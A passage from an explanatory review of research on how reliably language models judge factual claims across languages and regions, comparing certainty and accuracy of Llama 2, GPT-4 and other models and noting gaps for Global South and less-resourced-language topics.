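On Portuguese claims, Llama 2 7B gave a definite answer 82% of the time and was right in 63% of those cases. GPT-4 gave one 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases. At these rates, Llama would give about 52 right verdicts and 30 wrong ones per 100 claims, while GPT-4 would give about 22 right and 5 wrong. Llama would judge more claims correctly, but its users couldn't tell which of its verdicts to trust.

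Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with 1,000 about the Global South. Certainty was about 12% lower on claims about the South for Llama 2 7B and 13B, and 22% to 28% lower for most of the larger models. Accuracy on definite answers also fell for most models. The drop was 6% to 12% in five of them, including both small Llamas, which were therefore less reliable on these claims even though their certainty dropped only modestly.

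Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. Size may not be the cause. All the small models were Llama 2 or Mistral and most of the large ones came from OpenAI, so the pattern could also come from differences in how the companies trained their models to hedge. The models are also old. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about individual countries. Smaller models were more likely to refuse when a country was poorly documented, while the largest gave no such warning.

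### Thinly covered topics in English

Claims about local politics or small communities can be just as hard to check in English, because a model may process the language perfectly but lack background knowledge and sources. Minority speakers can also face the dialect problem that Tang and colleagues found with African American Language.

Researchers have measured very little of this bias on claims in African and other less-resourced languages. Even Qazi and colleagues don't separate English claims about the Global South from those in other languages, so the regional gap they found may partly reflect language.

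The closest evidence is indirect. In English, Qwen 3 14B answered 73.9% of Romanou and colleagues' questions about widely documented regional facts, but 43.9% of those about local facts. Vykopal and colleagues found that retrievers returned some popular fact-checks far too often and rarer ones too rarely. When Shah deleted many of the sentences most relevant to each English claim, Llama's score fell from 80% to 56%. Nearly all of those claims were false, so the result doesn't show what happens to a true claim with little support.

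If a direct test found higher error rates for such topics than for national news, testers could look for the cause by giving the model the right page for each claim. The cause would be the search or a lack of sources if the gap then disappeared, but if it remained, the model would be misjudging the evidence it was given.
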